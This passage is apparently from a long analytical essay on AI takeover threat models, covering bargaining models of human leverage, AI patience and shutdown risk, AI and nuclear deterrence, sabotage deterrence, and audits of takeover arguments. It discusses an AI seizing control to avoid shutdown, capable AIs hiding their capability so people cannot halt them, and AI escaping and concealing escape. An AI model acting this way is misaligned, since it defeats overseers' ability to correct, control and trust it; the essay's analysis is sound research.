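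None of this applies to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, as Goldstein acknowledges. He writes that models of strategy don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the disparity in power becomes extreme. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts so that humans and AIs can gain from repeated trade. As Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, that paper also sets aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

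The comparison with ants assumes that a superintelligence wouldn't need people, which many arguments about superintelligence have to show. People don't depend on ants for electricity, but an AI may depend on people for it. Goldstein defines his range by power rather than test scores, so an AI could far exceed human ability well before it had more than human-level power. How long it would then take to stop needing and fearing people is a separate question.

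### Mohseni's condition

Mohseni's paper extends the bargaining model to AIs of any capability. It is a reply to economists, heads of AI companies and others who hope that people and AIs will keep needing each other and that both will therefore benefit. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism.

A bargain guarantees much less than mutualism does. Someone who hands his wallet to a mugger is better off than if he had refused, but worse off than if he had never met the mugger. Mohseni therefore compares what people get from a bargain with both what they would get if bargaining failed and what they had before AI.

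The model has one unit of resources to divide. People receive a share x and the AI receives the rest. Four quantities matter most:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it depends on people completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- γ is the AI's cost of conflict, the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation.
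- α is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare. The rest of the weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal.
- x_h is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose first that the AI cares nothing for people, so that α = 0. If it refuses to deal with them, it produces θ − γ of its full output. If it leaves them a share x in return for their cooperation, it produces 1 − x. It prefers the deal when 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ + γ. A deal can therefore keep people above their old standard of living only if

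x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is human leverage. The 1 − θ is what the AI would lose without people's help, and γ is what it would lose in a conflict with them. (People must also receive enough to keep working, but in Mohseni's example that takes only 5% of the resources.)

In the same example, AI has made resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need only a third of them to live as well as before. If the AI could keep half its productivity without people, and they couldn't hurt it, it would give up as much as half the resources for their help, which is more than they need. If it could keep 80% of its productivity without them, it would give up at most 20% of the resources, and people would end up with about 71% of their old welfare at best. If they could also destroy a fifth of its potential output, it would give up as much as 40%, which is again enough. If the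 AI didn't need people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output to get enough.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose the AI depends on people completely but has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can hold out for longer. If people would lose half their old welfare in a breakdown, the AI needs to offer them only slightly more than the remaining half. Competition between people makes this worse, because groups that can sell the AI the same labour undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls the supply of chips might do well while everybody else does badly.

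When people have no leverage left (θ = 1 and γ = 0), only the AI's concern for them can keep them above the old standard. Write κ for the AI's capability, here its output per unit of resources. Human welfare before AI is about 0.63 in the model's units, and Mohseni proves that the alignment required is at least

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

When x_h is a third, this value rises from 0.35 at κ = 1 to 0.98 at κ = 100. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care about them more.

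Mohseni warns that particular values of α mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two sides' payoffs. The upward trend also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, in the sense that as it becomes more capable, it values extra resources more and more relative to how much people value them. Among the simulated cases where people were in the weakest position, the median alignment required was 0.98 under this assumption and 0.51 when the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability.

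An AI with the right concern for people might also be outcompeted by one without it. Suppose that aligned AIs leave a third of their resources to people, that misaligned AIs keep everything, and that each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned AIs will then spread unless sanctions take at least a third of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 80% of what those AIs have, the average loss is 40% and the misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, this works only while less than about 17% of that population is misaligned.

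### The assumption that human leverage falls

Mohseni proves these results for given values of θ and γ. The claim that human leverage falls as capability grows is an assumption, and Mohseni says that it does not follow from the model. Capability does not appear in the condition for a partnership that benefits both sides without alignment. If one AI were a thousand times as capable as another but both depended on people to the same degree, people could get the same share from each.

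Mohseni gives two reasons to expect the AI to become more independent: AI may learn to do all the work that people do, and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. Both expectations are reasonable, but how soon they would come true depends on mines, factories and robots as well as on the AI's intelligence.

Whether γ falls as the AI becomes more capable depends on the kind of damage people could do. Suppose they can destroy a fixed amount of output, equal at first to 0.4 of what the AI could produce. If its capability then doubles ten times, γ drops to about 0.0004. But if they can disable 40% of its data centres, and its output depends on those data centres, γ remains 0.4 however capable the AI becomes. It would fall only if the AI defended the data centres, built spares or moved them out of reach. The AI would have every reason to try, since it would be better off without a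 relationship that rests on γ alone.

People might respond by stopping development while they still have leverage. Mohseni shows that this would be hard to time. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weaker than it is, even if it is aligned. When highly capable AIs are rare enough and lose little by hiding their capability, they all hide it, and people can no longer use tests to decide when to act. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

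Matthew Barnett argued the other side on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024. According to Mohseni, Barnett replied that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni largely accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. The partnership would end, but people would keep what they had before.

The two disagree about how likely that case is. An AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni mentions horses as a precedent. Once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, the United States lost most of its horses and mules, although nobody had attacked them. Barnett's reply works well against the idea that an AI would harm people merely because they had become useless to it, but it is much weaker if more resources would always help the AI achieve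 its goal. People who value being able to correct an AI, as well as their standard of living, would lose something even if the AI were easy to satisfy.

### An economist's case for restraint

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) thinks that even an AI that is misaligned, greedy and stronger than humanity would usually not take everything. He imagines one that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people produce. The worst outcome happens only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient.

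Sanctions are credible if punishing a theft costs people less than putting up with it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival that takes less, so each AI has a reason to limit its theft. If there are no rivals, a patient AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything in the first year, s what it can seize in each later year, and T what it could collect every year as a tax. Let δ be the value it puts now on a unit of zinc a year from now. The AI prefers to tax if

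δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if seizing everything yields 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, and a tax yields 40 every year, the AI will tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind that could last indefinitely to be very patient. He adds that if the AI had only one opportunity to steal, people could produce just enough to live on unless it paid them in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

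The result depends on s being low. Thompson assumes that when people stop working, most zinc production stops too. If the AI could instead use its own machines to produce 50 a year from the seized mines, it would get 100 in the first year and 50 every year after, which beats a tax of 40 however patient it is. Thompson responds by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people, it might leave the mining to them because it had more valuable uses for its computing power. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people would add some value. To stay as well off as before, they would have to add more value than the resources they need are worth to the AI.

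Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI at the end. He expects it to have little reason to steal but allows that it might do great harm as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they would pay with if the AI wanted nothing they had.

His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. An AI could meet it while enslaving humanity and keeping its slaves healthy because healthy slaves produce more. His argument works best for a period when an AI is too strong to punish but still relies on human work. During that period, it gives a real reason to doubt that a stronger AI would simply take everything.

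### When patience makes an AI dangerous

Patience has the opposite effect in Denis Saklakov's model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). An AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and there is a 1% chance per period that people shut it down. It can accept that risk or "confront" them, which means taking a one-time loss of reward to gain permanent control. If it values each period at 99% of the one before, cooperating is worth about 50.25 to it and taking control is worth 99 minus the loss. It therefore confronts people if the loss is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 periods of reward. An AI that valued each period at only half the one before would never confront them.

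Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace with an AI that loses nothing by fighting, since rational people who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first. In Saklakov's model, short-sightedness makes AIs safe, but Thompson warns that designing them to be short-sighted could backfire. They disagree because Thompson's AI gets its income from what people produce, while Saklakov's AI gets nothing from people except the risk of being switched off. A patient AI has reason to preserve a source of income and to remove a danger, and people could be both.

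The risk of shutdown in this model isn't a threat in Schelling's sense, because it is the same however well the AI behaves. If people could credibly promise to shut the AI down only for misbehaviour, a well-behaved AI would face no such risk. Cooperation would then be worth 100 to the AI, which would have no reason to fight even if it lost nothing by fighting.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds. If an attempt could fail, and failure meant shutdown, the AI in his example would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. Its actual chance would depend on its access, its resources and how quickly people noticed and responded, none of which the model includes.

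## Whether a lead in AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

To rule the world, a state with superintelligence would have to dominate several countries that have nuclear weapons. Anyone who predicts that the first state to build superintelligence will manage this has to explain what happens to those weapons. Analysts have worked through the possibilities step by step.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It requires only enough surviving weapons to make the attacker regret attacking, so a state can have it without matching its opponent's economy, army or arsenal. In Fearon's bargaining model, the weaker state keeps the stronger one's cost of war high, however likely the stronger one is to win.

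Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed AI and deterrence on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence on matters that Russia's leaders consider vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth but can't make it give up what it cares about most. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to take the greater risk.

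Whoever leads in AI would therefore have to defeat the second strike or find a way round it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat it: destroy all the weapons before anyone can launch them, stop the order to launch from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### What each way would require

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are, but it has to hit them before their missiles launch. Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could pick out faint traces by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the attacker would have to build and deploy an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, some of them in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender could also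 jam the sensors, broadcast recordings of submarines or keep its submarines close to home.

Partial success has a precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. But it could never track them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI has a better chance of finding these, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and machine learning is good at recognising objects in photographs. But a defender can cheaply put netting over roads, hide trucks in tunnels or build decoys, none of which takes advanced AI. AI may even help the side that is hiding. The RAND researcher Edward Geist expects it to make military deception more effective, according to Perry World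 House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the example of underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

To stop a launch order, an attacker would have to disable a network that in the United States includes more than 150 separate systems. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit, so better intelligence about their location would not help. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, perhaps by delaying retaliation while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. But an attacker can't rehearse on the real network, because that might look like the start of a war.

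Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were lost, and Russia reportedly still maintains it.

Missile defence has to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors for this, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If each aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24. Warheads travel with decoys that cost much less than interceptors.

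Interceptors stationed in space could hit a rocket before it releases its warheads and decoys. But they would have to cover the whole planet, since nobody knows where the rockets will launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means, such as torpedoes or bombs smuggled in by land.

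### Why destroying 95% of the weapons isn't enough

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, Rodriguez (2026) writes that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Five per cent of an arsenal of 300 warheads is 15, which is enough to destroy several cities. For the attacker to be confident that nothing will survive, its chance of destroying each warhead has to be extremely close to 100%:

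| Chance of destroying each warhead | Expected survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

The last column treats each warhead as a separate target, but many warheads travel together. If a country had five submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all five 77% of the time. Otherwise at least one would survive, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

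A missile defence too weak to stop a full arsenal might still stop the warheads that survive an imperfect first strike, provided the attacker can deal with decoys. Suppose 15 warheads survive and the attacker fires six interceptors at each, with today's 55% accuracy. The attacker would use 90 interceptors and have an 88% chance of stopping all 15 warheads. If each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys, the attacker would need 990 interceptors.

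How many losses are too many is a political question. Winter-Levy describes a school of thought, long reflected in American policy, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that reducing the damage is worth a great deal. Most academics who study deterrence think the difference hardly matters, because no government would start a war if it expected to lose even a few cities. Lalwani adds that a president would have to believe an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese weapon, even though nobody could test the claim.

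All of this assumes that the attacker cares about its cities. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objected that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the surviving copies could rebuild. A second strike may therefore protect Russia from the United States without protecting anyone from an AI that acts for itself. It would deter such an AI only to the extent that the AI still needed what the missiles would destroy.

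### The case that a large lead would be enough

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that these obstacles are mostly matters of cost. The paper lists six things an attacker must do at once: prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines, find the trucks, destroy the silos, intercept what survives and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. None is physically impossible, but they have always been too expensive at the necessary scale.

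Pimpale's main tool is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the side building interceptors wins. That side could then afford fleets of satellites and drones to watch the oceans. In a longer study, Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order it.

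The argument depends on a country well ahead of its rivals having AI that can do most design and office work by the mid-2030s. The AI need not be superintelligent, and robots need not improve. The argument also depends on costs falling about tenfold, for which the evidence is weaker. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research, 21% to 22% to administration, and 31% to 51% to making and launching their products. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to drop by roughly 70% to 80%.

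Pimpale has some reason to expect that. A navigation instrument for satellites can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, and much of the rest goes to research and testing. But the same category includes welding, materials and launch operations, which automating intellectual work would affect much less.

The two opposing essays can also be used to check each other. If stopping one North Korean missile takes 1,600 interceptors, 100,000 interceptors would stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, or fewer if the missiles were faster. They could not stop a major power's whole arsenal but might stop the missiles left after a first strike, so Pimpale's plan depends on that strike being very successful.

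Surprise would help with that. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons and have only a handful of submarines at sea. But building a shield of that size would make surprise difficult. Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to disarm a rival. A state might disguise the purpose of its satellites during that time, but it couldn't hide the launches. A worried rival could send more submarines to sea and disperse its trucks without any new technology, though this would make accidents more likely. Pimpale replies that the leader's AI would find an answer to each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise new ones.

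*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes a much larger lead, in which automated research takes the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals in military technology. Even so, the essay considers it unlikely that the United States could disarm a major power just by finding and destroying its weapons. It argues that deterrence gives a state time, but that only a state with its own AI can make use of it. China could use the time to build new kinds of deterrent and would probably stay safe. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, would become economically irrelevant and might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

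The Soviet example supports only part of this. The Soviet Union collapsed partly under the strain of competing with a richer rival, but Russia inherited its nuclear weapons, and the United States still can't dictate to it. The essay also suggests that a leading state could make a series of small demands, each too minor to justify a nuclear war, but concedes that no one can predict which demand would provoke one.

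### Genius and speed in war

The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a more general reason to doubt that a better mind would win easily. In war, opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even if an AI found the best plan available, that plan would still be a gamble. Similarly, a perfect player of rock, paper, scissors still loses a third of the rounds to someone who chooses at random. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is often called brilliant, but it was also a gamble, because the attacking army could have been cut off if the Allies had understood the plan sooner.

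Weisiger also doubts that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes the other's main target. An army that relied on AI would therefore have to keep replacing its equipment, and the output of its factories would limit what it could do.

These points apply well to submarines and decoys, whose safety depends on the enemy having to guess, but less well to an AI that removes the need to guess. A random patrol route doesn't protect a submarine from someone who can watch the whole ocean. Weisiger considers weapons of that kind and replies that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, but Pimpale expects AI to change that.

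As Winter-Levy explains, the outcome then depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there will be periods in which a state's deterrent is vulnerable. The greatest danger may come from progress that rivals can't see. They would notice a country covering the ocean with sensors, but not one suddenly getting much better at analysing the data it already has. Even then, that country's armed forces would have to test the results, change their plans and persuade a leader to act, which Winter-Levy expects to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

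### Sabotage before the lead is too large

A state that doubts its deterrent will last could try to stop its rival from getting far enough ahead to threaten it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would do this by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, a stand-off they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". The sabotage would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalate, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres.

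The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas the sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They think it is feasible because the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and because security at most AI companies is poor.

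Critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the plan assumes. In 1949 British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, and the Modern War Institute expects nothing comparable to reveal the first superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds that AI improves gradually, so a state could approach the forbidden level without clearly crossing a line.

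Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They expect that stage to last months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that a vague limit can still deter, since the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But Amodei reported in 2026 that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which is the kind of gradual approach to such a line that MIRI had in mind. Even if full automation is a clear line in theory, a foreign intelligence service may find it hard to tell apart from 90% automation.

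Some also question how much sabotage would achieve. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. The MIRI essay reports that in simulations of a US–China race, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful, because the rival must divert resources to protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

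*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a harder objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat. By Schelling's standard, complying has to leave the victim better off than refusing would, so this threat is weak. An agreement in which both sides slow down would give the state a better reason to comply.

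Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that attacking American data centres was riskier than accepting the possibility of American domination. The leader's own nuclear deterrent therefore protects its AI projects while they are still vulnerable.

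Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument by dividing it into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

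Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 25%. The figures are Delaney's judgements, but someone who disagrees can say which one is wrong. A person who expects nuclear deterrence to survive would lower the first figure, because China would have less to fear.

Even if all three claims are true, sabotage works only early, as Pimpale points out, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AIs that matter. It can then use them to defend its data centres and can keep copies of them elsewhere. Unlike a second strike, which can deter for as long as the weapons survive, a threat of sabotage loses its force as the gap it was meant to prevent grows.

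### The temptation to fight first

A state that can't stop its rival by sabotage might start a preventive war before it grows weaker. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes done so. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might be tempted if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

The underlying difficulty is Fearon's commitment problem, since nobody could hold the leader to a promise to respect its rivals' independence. Delaney considers whether the United States could build such a promise into the AI by designing it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. The promise would then not depend on American goodwill. But Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint, and China would need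 some way to verify that the AI had the rule.

The claim that whoever gets superintelligence first will rule the world could cause a preventive war even if it is false, because a frightened government need only believe that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Weisiger expects such wars to be unlikely if leaders understand how limited the first mover's advantage would be, and Lalwani advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a "wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage would itself endanger the United States.

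The claim that a lead in AI could cancel nuclear retaliation is worth testing, and dividing it into steps has made that possible. Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about what an interceptor will cost, how well sensors can distinguish a submarine from a decoy, and whether a threatened country would notice in time to send more boats to sea. Governments keep some of the answers secret, and others depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. But evidence could settle each question, and a rival can count satellite launches without knowing the intelligence of the AI that designed the satellites.

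## How often the path is left out

Nobody seems to have counted how many arguments about superintelligence go into as much detail as the ones about nuclear retaliation. To measure this directly, someone would have to take a fair sample of arguments and check each one for the five links.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how often arguments leave out the path. It collected published scenarios in which people lose control of an AI and kept the 40 that described their causes in some detail. It then plotted 12 concrete ones by how much harm they would do and how hard it would be to stop. But a scenario can describe its causes and still leave out a step, so these numbers don't give the share of arguments that have a full path.

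Stix and colleagues also collected definitions of "loss of control", and some of these already include the disputed step from capability to escape. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy document, refers to an AI "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

In an older review of academic journals, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 and selected 16 peer-reviewed articles. Only three described what the AI would do, and half were philosophical discussions. Only one combined failures of oversight, containment and goals into a set of pathways to catastrophe. The search excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where much of the discussion took place, and researchers have written a great deal since.

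By 2025, general accounts of pathways to AI catastrophe were easy to find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists many accounts that sort the dangers into types, such as misuse and misaligned goals, or sudden and gradual catastrophes. But naming a type of pathway doesn't show that an AI could follow it to the end.

### What podcast guests leave unstated

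The best data on how people argue about AI come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which studied interviews, often two or three hours long, on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the lists and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Where an argument needed a premise that the guest hadn't stated, the models added it and marked it as unstated.

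Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests left out about a third of their causal premises, the claims about how one thing would lead to another, compared with 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts.

The 76% is not the share of arguments without a path. Leaving a premise unstated may be harmless, as with "human extinction would be bad", and guests left value judgements unstated even more often than causal claims. A guest could also state every premise and still argue straight from capability to victory.

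Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements but only 28.6% of the premises in these arguments. Forecasts were also overrepresented, and claims about current facts were underrepresented. The two sides therefore disagree especially often about how one event would cause another, which is what a path has to explain.

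The most common pessimistic mechanism appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. In the models' summary, AI systems become vastly more capable and pursue goals that don't match human welfare. They seek self-preservation and resources, and most possible goals have no place for humans. The last step is "A sufficiently capable misaligned AI therefore competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity". The earlier steps concern ability and motive, but the summary doesn't explain how the AI would get the resources it seeks, what it would do with them or why nobody would stop it. "Sufficiently" is ambiguous in the same way as in the third premise of the basic argument. Six arguments use another mechanism, in which humans cannot control, negotiate with or contest a far more capable AI.

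Some guests described more of the path. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, explained in general terms how an AI might escape its developers' control and hide its escape. In the models' version, it then improves itself unobserved "until it is smart enough to kill everyone". Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect access and concealment, but the physical means of killing everyone appeared only as a result of the AI being smart.

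Optimists leave out steps too. In four arguments, they claim that people can oversee an AI, unplug it or shut it down. The summary of these arguments omits who would notice the danger, who would have the authority to act, and whether the AI might already be running somewhere else. In three more, optimists argue that intelligence and autonomy can be separated, that people can maintain control, and that they can therefore avoid the risk. Only a few optimists appeal to physical limits. Two of them point out that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build, which would give society time to respond.

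The AI researcher Yann LeCun offered a fuller case for optimism. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that developers can add safeguards as they go. He also argues that new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, that people's own AI assistants will filter out manipulation by other AIs, and that good AIs can fight rogue ones. These claims could be wrong, but a critic can examine each one and ask, for example, whether the good AIs would have enough computers and authority to win.

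Pessimists gave an average of 5.85 premises for their conclusions across all topics, compared with 5.47 for optimists. This small difference is weak evidence of how often either group described a path, since someone could use all the extra premises to explain why an AI would have dangerous goals.

The study also has serious limits as evidence about missing paths. It covers one podcast, and a guest may skip a step in conversation that she has explained in a book. The models worked from summaries and then merged similar arguments into general mechanisms, so some steps may be missing because the models dropped them. Two doctoral students accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they compared them with the summaries, not the original conversations. Koçak and colleagues were studying disagreement, so they did not test whether an argument contained a path.

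### Three posts and three unanswered questions

Writers have more room than podcast guests to explain themselves. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum examined three well-known posts from 2022 that predict or warn of an AI takeover. They were Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, and Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Cotra was then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded.

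The critic found that the posts did not seriously answer three practical questions. The first was whether more and better thinking would greatly speed up science, which also depends on data, experiments and institutions. The second was how an AI would develop and build new weapons, which takes factories, materials and long testing. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. The third was how an AI would learn to manipulate large groups of people, and why they would follow it.

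On manipulation, the critic complained that writers often simply define the AI as having the necessary skill. Many intelligent people are bad at persuading others, so the skill doesn't obviously come with general problem-solving ability. A writer who includes it in the definition of AGI has assumed part of the path. (An AI trained on huge numbers of conversations with people would have an obvious way to learn persuasion, but a writer has to make that argument.)

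A reader who largely welcomed the critique replied that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than people, so the slow accumulation of ideas would also speed up. The same reader suggested that the subject is so undeveloped because there are studies of how to win wars, win elections and seize power in a dictatorship, but no general science of how an agent gains influence and uses it to achieve large goals.

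The critic chose both the posts and the questions, so the audit can't show how common the fault is. It also treats the three posts as more alike than they are. Karnofsky, for instance, argues that enough AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous, and says his argument doesn't require superintelligence.

### Eight texts against the five links

The table below compares the texts on the same five links. It covers the three posts and three books or scenarios that predict or describe a takeover: the takeover chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors; and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. It also includes two sceptical texts. The software engineer Grady Booch said in a 2016 TED talk that "we can always unplug them". The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote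 in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that without human cooperation, an AI that wanted power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat".

"Argued" means the authors give reasons why the AI would get past that link, whether or not the reasons are good. "Asserted" means they state or illustrate the step without showing why it would succeed. "Absent" means they don't address it. For the sceptics, the labels apply to reasons why the AI would fail. This is a reading of prominent texts, not a sample, and another reader might label some cells differently.

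| Text | Capability | Access and resources | Physical, economic or military means | Detection and response | Holding the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Argued | Asserted | Asserted | Argued | Asserted |
| Yudkowsky (2022) | Argued | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| Cotra (2022) | Argued | Argued | Asserted | Argued | Asserted |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Argued | Argued | Asserted | Argued | Absent |
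| *AI 2027* (2025) | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Asserted |
| Booch (2016, sceptical) | Absent | Asserted | Absent | Asserted | Absent |
| Pinker (2018, sceptical) | Argued | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Absent |

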